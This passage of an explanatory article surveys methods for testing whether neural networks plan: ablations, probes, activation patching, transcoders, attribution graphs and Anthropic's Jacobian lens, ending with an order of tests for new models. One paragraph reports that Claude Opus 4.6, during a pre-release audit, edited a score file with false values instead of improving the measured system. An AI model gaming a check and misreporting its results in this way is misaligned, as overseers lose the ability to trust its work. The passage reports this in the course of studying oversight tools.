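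The second imitator is harder to detect. It estimates from past rewards which state is currently good, then follows a fixed rule of choosing A if a is good and B if b is good. Its choices depended on past trials in almost the same way as the planner's, and it won about as often. Akam and colleagues still told the two apart by fitting both models to the choices, but they had 100,000 simulated trials for each learner. They warn that doing so would be harder with real data.

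Their results also show a dilemma in designing such tests. The original task gives little reason to plan. In their simulations, a simple habit learner won on 55.8 percent of trials and a planner on 55.7 percent, and *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* (2016) also found no advantage for planning. In the simpler version, the planner won on 64.9 percent of trials and the habit learner on 59.4 percent. But the clearer structure that gave the planner this advantage also made the imitators' rules easier to learn.

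Akam and colleagues doubt that such habits explain most results in people, who usually have the task explained to them and then do about 200 trials. They are more concerned about animals, which train for much longer. Even in people, a distracting second task disrupts apparent planning at first but not after a lot of extra practice, which may mean that a habit has taken over. Neural networks usually get far more practice than either people or animals, so this confound is a concern when they are tested on familiar problems.

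Researchers can also mistake planning for habit. Kuperwajs and colleagues cite work arguing that apparent habits may come from people who plan with wrong assumptions about the task.

Researchers can expose stored answers by changing something the answers depend on. Akam and colleagues suggest occasionally swapping which option usually leads to which state. A planner only has to learn the new connection, whereas a rule such as "after a reward in a, choose A" now gives the wrong answer. An older method changes the value of the outcome. A rat learns to press two levers for different foods, and experimenters then make one food unpleasant by pairing it with illness away from the levers. If the rat anticipates which food each lever brings, it should avoid the lever for that food straight away, even in a test where neither lever delivers anything. If it presses out of habit, it should keep pressing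 that lever as before.

### Planning that happened during training

Kuperwajs and colleagues describe models in which a person's habit system learns from the planning system's computations as well as from experience. In another model, called plan-until-habit, a person searches a few steps ahead and relies on stored values beyond that.

Leela combines planning and heuristics. Its external search explores some moves and uses the network's estimates for the positions it reaches, and during training the network learns from the results of past searches. When the network finds a combination with the search switched off, it may be looking ahead, or it may be applying a pattern it learned from those searches.

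Jenner and colleagues' experiments rule out the possibility that Leela stores a move for each position, but not that it stores the multi-move patterns p.b. suspected. Changing the rules or goals would be a better test. Leela has no input for specifying such a change, so researchers would have to retrain it slightly and check how far the change spreads.

Bush and colleagues' levels with added walls come close to such a test for the DRC agent. The agent found new routes around those walls, which complete stored routes wouldn't explain, but applying the same local rules to the new board would.

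### How much of the behaviour depends on planning?

If planning and heuristics can coexist, a more useful question is how much each contributes to a given kind of behaviour. Daw and colleagues' value of 0.39 is one such estimate. In their model, every first choice mixes planning and habit in the same proportion, so the value doesn't mean that people planned 39 percent of their choices.

In a network, ablation could give a more direct estimate. Researchers would first identify the components that do the planning and those that hold the competing heuristics, then disable each group separately and both together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent performed as follows on levels with long solutions:

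| Components left working | Levels solved |
|---|---|
| Planner and heuristics | 90% |
| Heuristics only | 60% |
| Planner only | 85% |
| Neither | 20% |

Restoring the planner when neither group works adds 65 percentage points. Disabling it in the intact agent lowers performance by only 30 points because the heuristics can solve many of the same levels, so that figure alone makes planning seem fairly unimportant. The average of the two, 47.5 points, is the planner's Shapley value, a game-theory measure of each contributor's share of a joint result. The same calculation gives the heuristics 22.5 points, and the two shares account for the full 70-point difference between the first and last rows.

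The closest existing result is Taufeeque and colleagues' ablation of the DRC agent, where erasing the route channels did far more damage than erasing the others. The two drops in performance can't be converted into shares for planning and heuristics, because the team didn't erase both groups together and some of the other channels only record where the targets are. The ablation also removed only what the channels had carried over from earlier steps, so the agent could still rebuild part of its plan from the board. It therefore measures how much the agent relies on remembering its plan, which may be less than how much it relies on planning.

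Any such estimate also needs the usual control for general damage, which is to damage the same number of randomly chosen components. It should be calculated separately for each kind of problem, because a single overall percentage could mislead. For example, weakening Leela's preference for safe play makes it solve more of the forgotten puzzles, so that heuristic's contribution would be negative on these puzzles, even if it helps Leela win most of its ordinary games.

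## Which of these tests can current interpretability tools run?

Measuring how much a network relies on planning requires access to its components. Researchers can run most of the four tests on small game-playing networks. On open language models they can run all four in some form, though mainly on very short plans. For the leading closed models, outside researchers can study only the text the models produce.

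| Test | Small recurrent agents | Chess networks | Open language models | Leading closed models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More computation | Done in Sokoban. Missing: long and short levels with equal starting success | Partly done. Recurrent networks can take extra passes, but Leela can't. Missing: results by solution length | Possible now on looped models. Missing: planning problems of matched difficulty | Possible now for written reasoning. Outsiders have no tool for adding internal passes |
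| Reuse | Possible now. Missing: components chosen on one kind of level and ablated on another | Partly done, one attention head at a time. Missing: ablation of whole groups of heads | Done for copying and arithmetic, partly done for planned words. Missing: matched planning problems from different domains | Partly done by Anthropic, for facts. Missing: a test on plans, and outside access |
| Replanning | Done in Sokoban, on the board and inside the network. Missing: a large random sample | No tool yet for making Leela prepare for a chosen future move | Done for single planned words. Missing: a known representation of a longer plan | Done by Anthropic for rhymes. Outsiders can change the problem but not the activations |
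| Errors | Possible now. Missing: short unfamiliar levels and long familiar ones | Partly done on puzzles and compositions. Missing: a control for surprising first moves | Done with renamed problems. Missing: separate control of length and familiarity | As for open models, since the test needs only answers |

### What each test requires

Researchers can test the effect of computation with almost no interpretability, because they only count solved problems, but they need a system whose number of steps they can vary. Leela always runs its 15 layers once, so the nearest substitute is to compare chess networks with different numbers of layers. But those are separate networks, and they may have learned different methods in training.

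To run the reuse test, researchers have to find the components that matter for one kind of problem, then recognise the same components while the network works on another. This is easiest with fixed units such as the DRC agent's channels or Leela's attention heads. In a language model, a single planned word may involve dozens of features, and another task may use a different set.

There are two ways to test replanning. Anyone can change the problem midway and score what the system does next. Editing the plan itself is harder, because it requires knowing where the network stores the plan and what pattern of activations would represent a different one. Researchers don't yet know this for Leela.

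Building an error profile requires only the model's behaviour and an independent measure of difficulty. For a Sokoban level or a Blocksworld problem, a solver can supply that measure by finding the length of the shortest solution. A request to plan a wedding has no comparable measure, because people would disagree about how many steps the problem has and whether the answer is right.

### Why games are easier

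In a game, researchers know what a plan would contain before they look for it. A chess engine supplies the winning line, so they can search Leela's activations for the square where a rook will land two moves later. Leela has separate activations for each square, so they also know where to look. Its 64 squares and 15 layers give 960 places to patch, and knowing the square reduces this to 15.

Language offers neither advantage. Nainani and colleagues calculated what it would take to test every feature of Gemma-2-2B on a prompt of 100 tokens. The model has 26 layers with about 16,000 features each, so there are 26 × 16,000 × 100 combinations, or about 42 million. (The paper gives 4.2 million, which seems to be a slip.)

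Most of that number comes from not knowing what the plan looks like. It might be a particular word, a sound or a general topic, and the researcher has to consider features for all of them, which multiplies the number by 16,000. The size of the model contributes less, since Gemma has 26 × 100 = 2,600 combinations of layer and position, less than three times as many as Leela.

Studying games can also lead researchers to look only for plans made of specific moves. A chess network might plan in broader terms, such as a kingside attack, without representing the exact squares. A probe for future moves would then find little, even though the network was planning.

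### Probes and patching

A large enough probe can learn the task itself, in which case its success is weak evidence about the network. Ma and Rui warn that flexible probes can also memorise their labels. One control is to train the same probe on arbitrary labels, such as a random number for each rhyme. If the probe gets 80 percent of the real labels right and 75 percent of the arbitrary ones, its capacity probably explains most of its success. The raw-board probes for the DRC agent and the untrained copy of Leela are similar controls.

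These controls don't remove biases in the data. Ma and Rui trained their rhyme probes on couplets whose first lines came from Claude Sonnet 4.6. They asked for varied subjects and rhymes but acknowledge that hidden regularities in the couplets might still have inflated the scores.

Patching doesn't require training a probe, but its results depend on which input supplies the replacement activations. Patching at Gemma-3-27B's line break redirected an average of 63 percent of lines across five pairs of poems, but the share for individual pairs ranged from 40 to 90 percent, so a different choice of pairs could have changed the average considerably. The direction of the effect is more certain. Replacing the activations at the last word of the first line with zeros, or with those from a sentence about the weather, almost never produced the new rhyme.

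The two inputs should also differ as little as possible, because activations at the end of a prompt can carry information about all the text before them. If one poem is about a shipwreck and the other about a garden, patching might transfer the subject, which might then lead the model to the rhyme. Jacopin therefore used pairs of poems that differed in a single word. Jacopin also patched at positions where the two poems' activations had to be identical, which should change nothing. This check exposed a fault in an earlier version of the code.

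Patching one component at a time can miss a mechanism that many components share. In Ma and Rui's simpler test of attention heads, patching the top three heads together had almost no effect, while patching the top five redirected 46 percent of lines. Someone who stopped at three would have concluded that these heads didn't matter. In a stricter version of the test, however, the share of redirected lines fell from 57 percent with five heads to 32 percent with fifteen.

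Different tools can locate a plan in the same place but give different estimates of how much it matters. Steering at Gemma's line break redirected 85 to 95 percent of lines across layers 30 to 40, while patching peaked at 63 percent. Because both methods identify the same location, we can be fairly confident of it, but neither percentage measures how often the model relies on that location without intervention.

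### Transcoders and attribution graphs

Transcoders let researchers look for a plan without deciding in advance what it contains, though they can miss features, as may have happened in the rhyme studies. Feature circuits are also incomplete. Nainani and colleagues, who used sparse autoencoders, accepted a circuit once it recovered at least 60 percent of the model's prediction for the next token. Even then, each circuit contained 20,000 to 30,000 combinations of feature, layer and position.

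Results can depend more on the transcoder than on the model. Jacopin applied one procedure to seven combinations of model, transcoder and rhyme, and the largest effect varied across them by more than six orders of magnitude. In one case, swapping the added feature for one that better matched the target word increased the effect from 3.5 to 33,860 times the baseline probability.

For the second figure, the word's probability after the edit was still only 0.9 percent, because the baseline was so low. A ratio reported alone can therefore make an edit look effective when it would almost never change what the model writes.

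Jacopin also found that the features used in these edits were inactive at the position where the edits worked. So "suppressing" them there couldn't remove a plan and only pushed the activations in a new direction. Before treating such an edit as evidence about a plan, researchers should check that the feature was active at that position.

An attribution graph shows which features influenced which others, and finally the output, on a particular prompt. Hanna and Ameisen explain that the direct effects in their graphs are exact only if the model's attention patterns stay fixed, along with the scaling factors that keep its activations in a normal range. Attention determines which earlier words the model draws on, so a graph with fixed attention patterns can show what information moved from one word to another, but not why the model drew on that earlier word.

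That omission could hide part of a plan. When Qwen-3 writes a couplet, it uses its attention patterns to look back at the first line for a rhyme, so Hanna and Ameisen had to test that step separately. If a model compared two possible routes by shifting its attention between them, an attribution graph might show the chosen route but not the comparison.

### When several circuits fit

More than one circuit may reproduce a network's behaviour. Suppose a light should come on when exactly one of two switches is on. A network could check that at least one switch is on and that they aren't both on. Or it could check separately whether only the first is on and whether only the second is on, and turn on the light in either case. Both methods give the right answer for all four settings of the switches.

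*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) studied simple logical tasks of this kind in networks small enough to list every candidate explanation. Several circuits could reproduce a network's behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. Several algorithms also matched the same network under causal tests, and one algorithm could match different parts of the network's activations.

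Nobody can list every candidate explanation for a large language model, so we can't assume the problem disappears there. Explanations can also take forms other than circuits. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) mentions work from the 1990s that grouped a recurrent network's internal states and described the network as a machine that moves between the groups.

We don't need a unique explanation to judge whether a network plans. If five circuits fit the network equally well and all five generate and compare routes, we have good reason to say that it plans. But if one circuit compares routes and another applies a list of rules, researchers need an intervention for which the two predict different results.

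*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) similarly recommends that researchers treat an explanation as a statistical estimate, state how uncertain it is and test it against explicit alternatives. The title refers to a brain-imaging study in which a standard analysis seemed to find social emotions in a dead salmon. Probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal methods can likewise produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

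Jacopin's random controls showed that the size of a feature's effect was more informative than its location. In the trained Gemma model, random features had their greatest effect at the same position as the chosen rhyme feature in all ten attempts, so the location was weak evidence about rhyme. But the rhyme feature raised the probability of its preferred word to 48 percent, while no random feature raised its own above 0.0004 percent. The large effect disappeared when Jacopin ran the same procedure on a version of Gemma with random weights.

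### What Anthropic has published about its own models

Much of the public evidence about planning inside closed models comes from Anthropic. After the "rabbit" study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, its main contribution is *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), which mostly studies Claude Sonnet 4.5. The paper introduces the Jacobian lens, which lists the words that a model's activations make it more likely to output, now or later.

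To build the lens, the team measured how a small change in the activations at layer ℓ affects the final layer, both at the same position and at later ones. They averaged these effects over 1,000 prompts to get a matrix J_ℓ for each layer. For activations h_ℓ, the lens gives each word in the vocabulary a score:

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

W is the matrix the model uses to turn its final activations into word scores, norm is its usual rescaling step, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The averaging is meant to separate the model's general readiness to output a word from the word's role in one prompt. Researchers can also swap two words by exchanging the strengths of their directions in the activations.

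The paper does test a planned output. Given the line "The soldier marched into the night", Sonnet 4.5 wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight". At the start of that second line, the lens already showed "fight". When the team replaced "fight" with "light", the ending changed from "coming fight" to "morning light".

As with Haiku's green meadow, the change before the rhyme, from "coming" to "morning", is the useful part. But "morning light" is a stock phrase, so association could explain the change. This is also a single example, with no success rate over many couplets. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes the whole line as changing, but only the last two words change in the paper's example.

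Gurnee and colleagues also tested reuse. They swapped "France" for "China" in prompts about the country's capital, language and continent, and the same edit changed all three answers to the correct ones for China. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, swaps put the expected answer first in 76 of 192 trials. Doubling the strength of the swap raised this to 101. Swaps worked best for countries and poorly for numbers.

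These results show that many processes can use the same representation, but not that a single planning process is at work, because an ensemble could also have separate rules for capitals and languages that all take "France" as their input. A comparable test of planning would swap a goal, such as a destination, and check whether the model then chose a suitable train, packing list and departure time.

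Another experiment is closer to a choice of action. The prompt contained a history of choices between A and B and a statement that the last outcome had made the model happy or sad. The model then had to repeat its choice or switch. Swapping the representations for "repeat" and "switch" reversed its answer. This is evidence that an internal strategy controls the choice, but, as in the two-step task, the strategy could be a habit.

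A more basic limitation for longer plans is that the lens produces an unordered list of single words, which the team acknowledges doesn't show how the concepts relate to one another. We couldn't tell which block goes on top from a list containing "red", "blue" and "stack". The lens also returns some words that nobody can make sense of, and little of its output from the first third of the layers is readable.

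Researchers might recover some of this structure from the order in which words appear across layers. When Claude Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, 21 appeared in the lens first, then 42 at a later layer and 49 near the end. Researchers could look for the intermediate states of a Blocksworld problem in the same way. But a planner that works backward from the goal might represent the last move first, so the order across layers might not match the order of the moves.

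### What outsiders can check

Anthropic has released code for the lens and a demonstration on open models. The demonstration is on Neuronpedia, a site for exploring the insides of language models. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an independent explanation of the method, reproduces a small example on an open model. So outsiders can check whether the lens works in general, but not whether "fight" was present in Sonnet 4.5 before the line began.

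The earlier rhyme result has the same problem. It depends on a private model and a private transcoder with 30 million features, and Jacopin notes that nobody outside Anthropic has checked it from start to finish. Results on open models, whether positive or negative, don't settle what happens in Claude, because models of similar size differ in where, or whether, they plan a rhyme.

Outsiders can still run every test that requires only text. They can compare errors on familiar and renamed problems, change a constraint halfway through a task and, where the service allows it, vary how long the model reasons. For tests that require more than text, a developer could let outside researchers submit experiments and receive the results without seeing the weights. The researchers would need to choose the prompts and controls themselves, because a developer's best examples can't show how often an effect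 occurs.

Anthropic also used the lens in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release. During the audit, the model edited a score file instead of improving the system the score measured, and the lens showed "manipulation" as the model typed the false values. This might be useful for catching misconduct, but it isn't evidence of planning, because the word appeared when the model was already editing the file.

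### When the plan is in the text

A reasoning model can write its plan down, which makes the plan much easier to find but also changes what the internal tests measure. Gurnee and colleagues removed the strongest directions the lens found in Sonnet 4.5's activations. This hurt the model's answers to school arithmetic problems much less when it wrote out its steps than when it answered directly. The researchers suggest that the model writes down what it would otherwise have to hold internally.

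If the same is true of plans, damaging a model's internal plan could seem harmless because the model can read a copy in its own text. Researchers should therefore run the ablation with and without written reasoning. If it has a large effect only when the model can't write out its reasoning, that would suggest the text had stored the plan, though the process that produced the plan could still be internal.

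We also can't assume that a model follows the plan it writes. Researchers could test this by making the written and internal plans disagree. Suppose a model has written that a delivery van will take the north bridge. Researchers could leave the text alone and edit the activations towards the south bridge, then edit the text and leave the activations alone, and see which version the later directions follow. If the directions follow the text in both cases, the model is using the written plan. This test requires knowing how the model represents the route internally, which nobody yet knows for a problem like this.

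Attribution graphs are impractical for long reasoning outputs because each graph usually explains a single output token. QwQ-32B wrote 15,000 or more tokens on some disguised Blocksworld problems, and a complete account would need a graph for every token. Researchers would have to select a few points where the model makes or changes a decision, and a poor selection could miss the comparison they were looking for.

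### An order of work for a new model

A researcher with a new open model and a limited budget can run the tests in the following order, which puts the cheapest informative ones first. A researcher with a closed model would normally have to stop after the third step.

1. Collect errors. Use problems with a solver, vary length and familiarity separately, and include renamed versions. If the model solves long familiar problems but fails short unfamiliar ones, unified planning is already less likely. First check that it understood the rules of the problems it failed.
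2. Add computation on the same problems, through extra loops if the model has them or a longer reasoning budget if it doesn't. Compare long and short problems that the model solves equally often at the start.
3. Change a fact midway and score the whole continuation. Include changes whose consequences appear only many steps later.
4. Look for a plan representation. Train small probes with the controls described above, then patch the most promising places using inputs that differ in a single detail. Ma and Rui's patching tests needed only five pairs of poems and 20 samples per pair at each layer and position, far less data than their steering tests.
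5. Edit the plan while leaving the problem unchanged. Check whether distant steps change to fit the edit, and compare it with random edits of the same size.
6. Ablate the components from steps 4 and 5 on a planning problem from an unrelated domain, and on a control task with the same vocabulary but nothing to plan. Test groups of components as well as single ones.
7. Use transcoders and attribution graphs to study how the model generates and compares its options. With ready-made transcoders for models of up to 14 billion parameters, Hanna and Ameisen's experiments take about a day on one high-end graphics processor and up to three terabytes of storage. Larger models seldom have open transcoders, and training a set is, as Ma and Rui put it, "effectively a second training run". It makes sense to pay for this only after the earlier steps have found a plan worth explaining.
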